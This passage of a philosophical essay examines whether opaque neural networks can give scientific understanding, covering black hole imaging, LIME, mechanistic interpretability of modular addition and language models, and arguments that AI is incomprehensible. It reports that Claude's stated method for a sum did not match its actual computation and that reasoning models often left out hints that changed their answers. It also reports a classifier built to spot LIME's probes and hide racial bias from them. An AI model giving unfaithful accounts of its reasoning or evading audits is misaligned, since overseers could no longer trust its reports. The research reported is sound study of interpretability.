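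But Beisbart concedes much to this view when scientists do more than run a network once and read off the answer. In a study by Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger, a machine learning model reproduced the observed warming of the earth only when its inputs included human influence on the climate. This supports the claim that people have caused some of the warming, but only if the model tracks the relationship correctly and changing that input does not also change some other cause, much as Woodward requires of an intervention. The researchers needed to know quite a lot about the climate to judge whether these conditions held, but they did not need a detailed account of how the model worked inside.

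### Regularities without causes

Sara Pernille Jensen thinks Sullivan's comparison with Schelling is misleading. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), she argues that machine learning models resemble *phenomenological models*, which describe regularities without giving their causes. A tide table is a simple example. Schelling's model was a toy, and there was little reason to think it described real neighbourhoods until somebody tested it. A trained network, in contrast, gets its regularities from observations. Jensen thinks scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind those regularities, and she calls this gap *mechanism uncertainty*. *Machine learning and theory ladenness* (2026) also compares machine learning models with phenomenological ones, and concludes that building them mostly does not depend on the theories of the science that uses them.

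Jensen's description fits the face network better than Sullivan's does. The photographs were related to how people described their sexual orientation. The mistake was to assume that hormones explained this link, when much of it may have come from grooming. Deep Patient's trouble with diabetes raises a similar question about whether a pattern in the records comes from the disease or from doctors' habits.

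Sullivan could reply that evidence about the mechanism is part of what she means by a link. But the comparison with toy models still suggests the wrong research. To test Schelling's model, Clark had to find out whether real people have the preferences Schelling gave his coins. A network's developers have not assumed any particular cause, so a researcher first has to work out what might be producing the pattern. The observations a network was trained on also don't guarantee that the regularity it found will continue to hold. The regularity the retina classifiers relied on did not hold for images from a new type of camera.

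### How much counts as understanding

The parties disagree more about what counts as understanding than about what networks can do. Sullivan deliberately does not commit to a particular theory of understanding. Räz and Beisbart distinguish *explanatory understanding* from *objectual understanding*. Explanatory understanding is knowing why something happens, while objectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected, whether or not the connections are causal. They agree that networks can improve objectual understanding.

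Suppose Deep Patient leads a psychiatrist to notice that people diagnosed with schizophrenia often had a certain sleep problem years earlier. She now knows more about how the illness usually develops, and she may recognise it sooner. If a patient's parents ask whether treating the sleep problem would have prevented the illness, she cannot say. The network has already given her some understanding by the weaker standard, but by the stronger one it has only given her a reason to run a trial.

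The stronger standard seems more appropriate when the question is *why* people develop schizophrenia, and by that standard Räz and Beisbart are right about the network on its own. Sullivan's view is more convincing as a claim about the whole investigation. If the trial showed that treating the sleep problem prevented some cases, the network would have helped the psychiatrist learn something about the causes of schizophrenia, even if she still did not know how it had found the pattern.

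### Imaging black holes

Astronomers face this question in practice when they decide whether to use opaque networks to make images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) combines radio telescopes around the world to act like a single dish the size of the Earth. Each pair of telescopes samples one part of the information needed for an image, and eight telescopes form only 28 pairs. Many very different images fit such sparse data. To choose among them, astronomers build assumptions into their imaging programs, such as that the image is smooth and its brightness is never negative.

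In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) report that the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) had not yet used machine learning in its official imaging papers. The main reason to start is speed. The EHT took until 2024 to publish its image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 from 2018 data, and astronomers plan to go from observing for about a week a year to observing all year round.

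R2D2, a method developed for a different radio telescope, shows what the machine learning step might do. It uses a series of networks to improve an image in stages. Each network $N_i$ receives the previous image and the *residual*, the part of the data that this image does not account for, and returns a correction:

$$\text{image}_i = \text{image}_{i-1} + N_i(\text{residual}_{i-1},\ \text{image}_{i-1})$$

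Astronomers can inspect the image after every stage, but they can't see why a network made a particular correction.

Doboszewski and Elder think that astronomers could trust such a method without looking inside it, provided other checks are in place. Researchers must keep track of biases the method may introduce and test it on questions that other methods have already answered. The training data must also cover a wide range of physical possibilities, as an example from cosmology shows. A network could infer the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations.

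When astronomers want to go beyond what they have already observed, Doboszewski and Elder require the results to agree with those of independent methods. The EHT already works this way. Its teams trusted the ring around the black hole in M87 because several different imaging methods found it, but they did not trust the positions of the bright spots on the ring, which moved when they changed the method or its settings. If a fast network monitored the same black hole, astronomers could rerun the older programs whenever something surprising appeared.

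The PRIMO method does worse on these checks, although it is *less* opaque than a deep network. Its developers trained it on 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes to learn how fine details correlate with coarser structure. In 2023 they published a PRIMO image of the M87 black hole that was about twice as sharp as earlier ones. Doboszewski and Elder do not consider the extra detail reliable, because it is finer than the telescope can resolve and no independent method can confirm it. PRIMO also relies on an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the EHT's earlier analysis of the same observations, so its agreement with earlier images is weaker evidence than it seems. This supports Sullivan's view that outside evidence can matter more than how much we can see of a model's inner workings.

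But these checks, which are designed to show that an image is accurate, don't explain what it shows. For that, astronomers use general relativity and simulations of hot gas around the black hole. When the EHT compared simulations of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with eleven facts drawn from observations, every simulation failed to match at least one. Six had seemed to match all eleven, but they failed when researchers ran them for longer. The researchers cannot tell whether the simulations leave out some physics, one of the measurements is wrong, or the numerical methods are at fault.

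That analysis involved no machine learning, yet Doboszewski and Elder consider its opacity the most worrying in black hole imaging. They see little need for astronomers to look inside an imaging network that passes their checks, but they want astronomers to look inside these simulations. Outside evidence has shown that the simulations are wrong somewhere, and astronomers need to know which assumption is responsible in order to correct them.

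## The view that the explanation can be recovered from inside the system

When a simulation turns out to be wrong, astronomers can check its assumptions because people wrote them down, but nobody wrote down what a trained network relies on. Some researchers think we can still find out, either by approximating the network with a simpler model or by analyzing its parts. If they are right, a network is opaque only until we have studied it enough.

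### Approximation or rationalisation

The less demanding option is a post hoc explanation. One widely used method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain why a bank's network turned down a loan applicant, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her application and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients indicate which facts about her mattered most.

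Suppose the network simply multiplies income $I$, in tens of thousands of pounds, by years in the current job, $Y$. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 6. Around her application, LIME would find something close to

$$\text{score} \approx 2I + 3Y - 6$$

If she earned £1,000 more, the equation and the network would both give 6.2. For somebody who earns £60,000 but started work today, the equation gives 6 and the network gives 0.

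The equation works differently from the network and sometimes disagrees with it. Boris Babic and colleagues therefore call such explanations "fool's gold" that gives people a false impression of understanding the network. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the *rationalisation objection*. He accepts both facts and notes, as Rudin does, that a readable approximation that never disagreed with the network would make the network unnecessary. But he argues that an explanation with these faults can still provide considerable understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same faults.

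His main comparison is with the ideal gas law, which falsely assumes that molecules don't interact. The assumption makes the law simple enough to use, and a competent reader can infer from it that the interactions hardly matter. LIME similarly sets the influence of minor features to zero. Other models leave out things that do matter, to make one pattern easier to see. To explain how vampire bats could have evolved to feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. LIME likewise leaves out the effects of large changes to a loan application, because an applicant mostly wants to know which small changes would have got her the loan.

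An approximation can therefore be useful even if it is false. But while physicists know the limits of the gas law, a loan applicant who receives LIME's equation usually doesn't know how far beyond her own case it holds, and the bank may not know either.

The reply also fails when an approximation is wrong about what people want to know. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that judged real criminal defendants by their race. It could recognise the artificial cases that LIME generates, and on those it used a harmless feature instead. LIME then reported that the harmless feature mattered most. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had found a different fault in 2018. When they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, some kinds of saliency map barely changed, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

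Fleisher concedes that some explanation methods are easy to fool and that different methods often disagree about which features mattered. He argues that we should judge these approximations as we judge scientific models, by how well they fit the evidence and predict new cases. That standard seems fair, but it requires testing each explanation against the network before anyone relies on it.

### Studying a network like an organism

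A well-tested approximation might explain one decision and still reveal little about how the network works as a whole. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks much as biologists study organisms, by looking for parts that do a particular job, working out how the parts interact, and checking the result by experiment. A part need not be a single unit, since a function may be spread over many units.

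Their argument for the extra effort uses CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method like LIME could show that the label had affected the answer, but not why. When researchers looked inside the network, they found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knew this could predict that other labels would cause similar errors. Testers might also have found the weakness by trying labels at random, but they would first have had to think of testing labels.

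The most detailed example in Kästner and Crook is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team found units in the classifier's early layers that seemed to detect curves, and traced their connections back to the input. Units that detect short edges feed into units that detect lines and slight curves, which feed into the curve detectors. This circuit uses about 50,000 weights, which were set by training.

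The units might still have been detecting particular curved objects, such as the rim of a cup, so the team showed them artificial curves in different colours, filled and unfilled. The units responded to all of them. One team member then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the team's account, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence for the account, because a badly mistaken one would be very unlikely to produce a working copy. But the account only explains how InceptionV1 detects curves, not how it recognises a dog.

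Kästner and Crook respond to the worry that large networks are too complicated for this kind of research by pointing out that patterns recur. Many of InceptionV1's units detect the same shape at different angles, so researchers who understand one largely understand the others. Kästner and Crook admit that the research is slow and expensive, but hope that findings about one network will often apply to others.

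### A network that adds by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) came close to explaining an entire network. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to add numbers *modulo* 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it became almost perfect on them too. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*.

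The team looked for patterns in the network's weights and the activity of its units to find out what it had learned. Nearly all of these values rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. This led them to an algorithm that turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

On a clock with seven hours, each hour is a turn of $w = 2\pi/7$, or about 51.4 degrees. Adding 5 and 4 means turning 257.1 degrees and then another 205.7, for a total of 462.9 degrees. That is one full circle plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2.

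The network can't add the angles directly, because it stores each one as a sine and a cosine. It has to combine these with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 5 and 4, the first line gives $(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$ and the second gives about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees. The network then scores every candidate answer $c$ by

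$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at zero and at every full turn, so the score is highest when $c$ is the right answer:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 hours on a single clock, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's 1 to be safe. The network therefore uses five clocks at once, whose hands turn by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times $2\pi/113$ per hour, respectively. An answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 on the first clock but −0.99 on the second. If all five clocks count equally, that answer's total is about 1.4, while the right answer's is 5.

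Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, but removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. If the account is right, only ten combinations of the activity of the 512 units in the network's middle layer should matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them raised it from almost nothing to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

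The team also used this account to work out what happens during grokking. They measured how much of the network's performance depended on the five frequencies at each stage of training. The network had built most of the algorithm well before its test score jumped. The score jumped while training was removing the memorised answers, which had been interfering.

This is an explanation by Woodward's standard, because it can be used to predict the effect of changing a particular part. It also shows why the network succeeds on new pairs, since the identities are true of all numbers, including those absent from its training data. Räz and Beisbart think scientists usually lack this sort of knowledge.

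The explanation isn't quite complete. The formulas describe 433 of the 512 units well, but Nanda and colleagues did not find such a simple description of the others. The conditions were also unusually good, because the network was tiny and mathematicians already had a theory of the task, so the team could recognise the identities when they saw them. The work still took a lot of manual effort, and they thought that researchers would have to automate much of it to study larger models.

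### The same sums by another method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many do not use this algorithm, called the Clock. Some use another, called the Pizza.

Both algorithms begin by placing the two numbers on a circle. The Clock adds their angles, while the Pizza takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the point is on. This is hard if the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the halfway point is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The Pizza's score for a candidate is therefore

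$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the second is the Clock's score. On the seven-hour clock, 1 + 1, 5 + 4, 2 + 0 and 6 + 3 all give 2. The Clock gives this answer a score of 1 for all four sums, but the Pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, in that order.

The team could use these scores to tell the algorithms apart, even though both kinds of network always gave the right answer. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores each circle produced by itself, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Small changes in design could switch a network from one algorithm to the other. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which is easier with *attention*, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Networks with weak attention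 tended to use the Pizza, which only needs absolute values.

Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left most of these unexplained. So a researcher who has explained one network can't assume that another with the same task and the same perfect score works the same way. This casts some doubt on Kästner and Crook's hope that findings will transfer between networks.

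The differences may matter less at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify any number from 0 to 14, for instance, by its remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5. In the networks, each circle similarly narrows down the answer, and together the circles identify it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the trigonometric method in a very different kind of network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

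Whether these networks share an explanation depends on the question being asked. The abstract account may satisfy someone who wants to know why the network gives the right answer, but an engineer who wants to know which sums it would get wrong first if it were slightly damaged needs to know that it uses the Pizza algorithm.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models are far larger, and nobody has a theory of everything they do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using a method Anthropic describes in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers train a more readable component to imitate some of the model's layers, then replace those layers with it. For a given prompt, they graph how the component's features influence one another and the output.

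The rationalisation objection applies here too, because the graph describes a replacement model that only approximates the original. The team checked the graph by altering the corresponding features in the original model and seeing whether the output changed as predicted.

When the model adds 36 and 59, two processes run in parallel. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

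When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The model probably learned to write such explanations from texts in which people explain their sums, while training separately gave it a way to do sums that no text describes. Its explanation is a correct account of the school method, but it does not describe what the model did.

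Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes another case, in which the model picked the result of a calculation first and then produced steps that led to it. Zerilli and Knott point out that people also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, but here researchers could compare the stated reasons with the process inside the model.

A model's written reasoning is in plain language, but it can leave out information that changed the model's answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. In cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Those models are now old, and the tests don't show how often reasoning misleads when a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps.

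Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the addition example. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only part of what the model was doing. For instance, they showed what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to those words. Even a good graph also explains the model's behaviour on only one prompt, whereas Nanda's account covers every input its network can receive.

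### What researchers now hope for

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change in a model's internal activity would affect the words it later produces, averaged over many contexts. Researchers can use it to list the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026), whether or not those concepts appear in its output.

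The team found that these concepts form a small part of the model's activity but are very important for reasoning. Once "France" is active in this part, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked this part, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but could no longer do tasks that required more complex thought. They compare this part to the *global workspace* that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain.

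Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with the team before publication, and they note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the Anthropic report changed partly in response. *J-Space*, an independent walk-through of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has experiences.

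For someone who wants to know how the model works, the more important limit is that most of its activity lies outside the workspace. Another is that the lens can show that the model is using the concept "France" without showing how it gets from there to "Paris", so researchers would still have to discover the algorithm by other means.

Some researchers no longer expect to find a complete explanation inside the system. Nanda now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, tools meant to separate a network's activity into features people can name. In March 2025 the team reported that these tools were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and gave them lower priority. Later that year, Nanda said in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field, in which researchers would understand a model deeply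 and reliably, was probably dead, though he still thought partial understanding would be useful. In December his team announced that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to narrower problems on which it could measure progress.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has been more hopeful. In April 2025 he set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027. This is also much less than a complete explanation, just as a doctor can detect most broken bones with an X-ray without being able to explain how bones grow.

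### The microprocessor test

A method can find real patterns in a system without explaining it. The lower hopes reflect this problem, which neuroscientists have faced for longer than AI researchers have. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Jonas and Kording chose this chip because engineers already understand it completely, which let them check whether the methods had worked.

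In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502 microprocessor while it ran three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Then they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Nearly half the transistors were necessary for every game, and about as many were necessary for none. Some were necessary for only one game, but they weren't specialized for that game. They carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, which one game happens to need at a moment when the others don't. A researcher who looked only at the test results could wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

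Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in producing it. A statistical method for finding shared patterns picked out the chip's clock signal. But no one could have learned from the results that the chip fetches instructions from memory, decodes them and carries them out.

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that brains differ from chips in many ways, and critics can add that three games cover a very narrow range of behaviour. But these points are hard to use in defence of methods that failed on the simpler system.

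Kästner and Crook answer a related objection, that biology is a poor guide because we don't yet understand brains either. They argue that artificial networks are easier to study because researchers know every weight, can perform any experiment, and can design networks to be more readable. The first two advantages are only partly reassuring, because Jonas and Kording also had a complete map of the chip and could interfere with any part of it.

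Their other argument is stronger. They want researchers to use many methods together to develop and test an account of the system, while Jonas and Kording applied each method more or less by itself. Nanda's team also removed parts of the modular addition network, but they removed frequencies, each spread over many units, to test an algorithm they had already worked out. If they had only switched off single units and recorded which sums went wrong, they might have concluded that one unit was responsible for 36 + 59.

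This leaves the problem of finding the right parts of a system whose algorithm nobody knows. The best response to Jonas and Kording may be to follow their example and test the methods on systems whose workings are already known. Grace Lindsay and David Bau proposed in 2023 that neuroscientists use artificial networks in this way. In the same year, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a program that turns a human-written algorithm into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check whether their methods recover the algorithm. A method that fails this test is probably no good, but because these networks are much tidier than trained ones, passing it doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a language model.

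## Whether machines could pass beyond human understanding

Interpretability methods that fail on today's language models may work in ten years, so their failure shows only that nobody understands these models yet. Some writers go further and argue that machines will produce results that people can never understand. They may mean that understanding the results would be impossible in practice, because an explanation would take too long to read or follow. Or they may mean that it would be impossible in principle, because human minds can't form the necessary concepts, a limit known as cognitive closure.

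A result can be called beyond human understanding because nobody can explain it yet, because it takes too many steps for anyone to work through, or because human minds can't grasp it. Each claim needs its own evidence. The physics of 1800 couldn't explain why the sun shines, but the explanation is now in school textbooks. Nobody will ever multiply a pair of trillion-digit numbers by hand, although a ten-year-old can understand every step. A dog will presumably never understand prime numbers, however long it lives. Someone baffled by a machine's result may not be able to tell which case applies.

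### Minds with blind spots

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term *cognitive closure* in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He defines a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. He imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It might notice that a heated gas presses harder on its container and wonder why, but it could never understand the reason because it could not form the idea of molecules.

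McGinn thinks that people are in this position about how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain produces it, but argues that we have no way to discover that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Our senses show us the brain as an object in space, and he can't imagine any arrangement of its parts that would make the link intelligible. He also argues that we couldn't infer the property as chemists inferred molecules. He thinks scientists form concepts of things they can't perceive by extending what they have observed, and need those concepts only to explain their observations. Since physical causes are enough to explain a brain's physical behaviour, nobody would arrive at the missing property this way.

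McGinn leaves open whether some other kind of mind could solve the problem of consciousness. One that thought about brains the way we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might even find it easy. A machine like that could understand consciousness and be unable to explain it to us. But he denies that a large increase in general intelligence would be enough, because a cleverer mind that formed its concepts in our way would have the same limitation. By this reasoning, a network that learned its concepts from human writing might also fail, however large it was. In the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *Too hard for our kind of mind* distinguishes two possibilities, that we aren't smart enough for the problem or that we are smart in the wrong way, and McGinn's argument depends on the second.

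Noam Chomsky divided open questions into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. Chomsky (2020) expects the properties that give the mind its enormous scope to limit it too. For example, he thinks that children learn their first language so quickly because their minds consider only certain kinds of grammar, a restriction that would also stop them from picking up a language of some other kind. If he is right, human minds probably have limits in other subjects too, but we can't infer from this where those limits are.

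One of Chomsky's examples is gravity. Newton thought it absurd that the sun could pull on the earth across empty space, and he looked for a mechanism for the rest of his life. In Chomsky's account on chomsky.info, Newton had to accept that some features of the material world are "inconceivable to us" but real. Chomsky's lecture *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) takes its title from David Hume, who thought Newton had returned nature's ultimate secrets to obscurity.

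Gravity is an awkward example of a permanent mystery. In 1915 Einstein replaced the idea of a pull across empty space with curved space-time, in which changes in gravity travel at the speed of light. Chomsky could answer that nobody can really picture curved space-time either. In that case, a mystery is only something we can't picture, and we may still have an excellent theory of it.

### Science that people can no longer follow

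Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity philosophers still use, is more concerned with what people can manage in practice. In a 2009 paper he described an *anthropocentric predicament*, in which scientists have to understand and judge methods that exceed their own abilities. Machines might one day do all the science, he wrote, but at present they calculate and people still have to make sense of the results. Human limits therefore still constrain research. For instance, scientists turn a simulation's millions of numbers into a picture so that they can take them in. He concluded that in a growing number of fields people are no longer the best authority on what is true. That may be right, but people can still understand a subject on which a machine is the better authority, as they do with long division and calculators.

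In 2006 the website Edge asked scientists for their most dangerous idea. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, answered that insight was becoming impossible, at least at the frontiers of mathematics. People could still find out what was true but were less and less able to see why. He thought they would have to take scientific findings on trust, which would make science authoritarian. He had in mind results such as the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 mathematicians reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them, which left many of their colleagues convinced but unsatisfied.

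In *The End of Insight*, the science writer John Horgan borrows his title from Strogatz and extends the worry beyond mathematics. He describes a conversation in which Strogatz and the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld point out that mathematical models work less well in biology and neuroscience than in physics, and that when a model does work, scientists often don't know why.

These examples show that scientists sometimes get an answer before an explanation. Evidence that insight is *ending* would have to show that the gap between the two lasts longer than it used to, or that fewer people ever close it. Neither the four-colour theorem nor the state of neuroscience shows this. Mathematicians know of no short proof that four colours suffice, but they have not proved that none exists.

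The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined the next stage in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in *Nature* written as an editorial in a scientific journal that hasn't received original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, have taken over science and share their findings directly from brain to brain. Ordinary scientists now study translations of metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work, and point detectors at a particle collider under the Gobi Desert. The editorial defends this work as real science because it still adds to what humans know.

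The story shows how hard it would be to recognise a limit on human understanding, though as fiction it proves nothing about real limits. Even the most brilliant humans find the translations puzzling and can't tell why. The translations may be bad, the readers may lack background that would take years to acquire, or their brains may be unable to hold the ideas. The editor hopes that somebody will find a therapy that gradually upgrades an adult mind to the metahuman level. If it worked, people could understand the papers, though they might no longer be human when they did.

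### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims to show that people could never understand some decisions of an advanced AI. He says such an AI would be *unexplainable*, meaning that nobody could give an explanation of those decisions that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He says it would also be *incomprehensible*, meaning that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of them. His arguments differ widely, and some are much better than others.

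He begins with a bank's network that considers a hundred facts about each loan applicant. If it explains a refusal with the two most important facts, it leaves out the other 98, which also contributed. If it lists all hundred with their weights, the explanation is accurate but useless. He concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the network starts every applicant at zero and approves scores above 50, a recent bankruptcy subtracts 80, and the other 99 facts together can add at most 100. An applicant with a recent bankruptcy can then score at most 20. "The bank refused you because of your bankruptcy" is a short and completely accurate explanation, since changing any or all of the other facts would have made no difference. Whether a refusal is this simple depends on the network and the applicant.

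To make the argument general, Yampolskiy compares explaining with compressing a computer file. He treats the model and its data as one long string of digits, and an explanation as a shorter string that loses nothing relevant. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but the number of shorter strings is only

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$$

so no method can shorten every string. This is correct, and the situation is even worse than it sounds, because no method can shorten more than about one string in 500 by ten bits or more.

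But these proportions are for all possible strings, most of which look like random noise, and trained networks are not a random selection of them. The network that learned to add modulo 113 had well over 100,000 weights, and Nanda and colleagues could describe most of what it did with five frequencies and some school trigonometry. Their account isn't perfect, so it fails Yampolskiy's definition, but so do the ideal gas law and nearly everything else scientists call an explanation. Compressibility is also the wrong measure of how hard something is to understand. The results of twenty coin tosses are usually incompressible, but anyone can understand them easily.

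Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility draws partly on intelligence tests. He suggests that some concepts might require an IQ above 250, which nobody has scored, and in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he proposes to measure an algorithm's complexity by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it. However, an IQ score ranks a person against other people. On the usual scale, a score of 250 would belong to about one person in $10^{23}$. The score doesn't measure how hard an idea is, so we can't use it to say that an idea lies 50 points beyond the cleverest human.

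A more promising comparison comes from the theory of computation. A machine with unlimited memory can check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, but one with a fixed amount of memory can't, because it eventually loses count of how many are still open. Yampolskiy thinks people would be like the limited machine compared with a superintelligence, which might hold a trillion items in mind where we hold about seven. But he admits that with infinite time people would belong to the same class of machine as the superintelligence, so the comparison supports only a practical limit. It also ignores that a person with a pencil can keep track of far more than seven open brackets.

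Yampolskiy's last argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and listable by a computer, some true statements cannot be proved from it. Yampolskiy matches decisions with statements and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this matching need not preserve meaning, which is a serious problem. If a program gives a certain output for a certain input, that fact always has a proof, namely the record of the program's steps. It may be impossible to prove that the output was the best one, but then the machine could not prove it from its axioms either, so the theorem creates no special barrier between machines and people.

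The practical worry remains that an AI's decision might depend on so many factors, each of which matters, that any accurate account would be too long for a person to use. Yampolskiy may well be right that this will happen, but he would need evidence from actual systems to show it.

### What two formal results show

Another result by Gödel, the *speed-up theorem* of 1936, bears more directly on length. It compares two systems of axioms, one stronger than the other. For instance, the stronger one might also allow reasoning about sets of numbers. Let $L$ be the length of a theorem's shortest proof. Pick any function $f$ that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows. There are infinitely many theorems $\varphi$, all provable in both systems, for which

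$$L_{\text{weak}}(\varphi) > f\big(L_{\text{strong}}(\varphi)\big)$$

If $f(n) = 10^{n^2}$, some theorem with a 100-symbol proof in the strong system would need a proof of more than $10^{10{,}000}$ symbols in the weak one.

Logicians often illustrate this with a sentence about its own proofs:

> This sentence has no proof in system A with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols.

Suppose that system A is consistent and that the sentence has a proof in system A of fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols. System A could check that proof symbol by symbol and so prove that it exists, which would prove the sentence false. A consistent system cannot prove a sentence both true and false, so the sentence has no such proof and is therefore true. This argument is short, but it assumes that system A is consistent, which Gödel showed system A cannot prove. System A can still prove the sentence by going through every string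 of fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of it. But since the sentence is true, any proof of it in system A needs at least $10^{100}$ symbols, and the visible universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms to write them with.

The example is artificial, but in 1987 the logician George Boolos found a more natural one, an inference about a fast-growing function. Proving it in ordinary logic takes far too many steps to write down, but the proof takes only about a page in a logic that also allows statements about properties in general.

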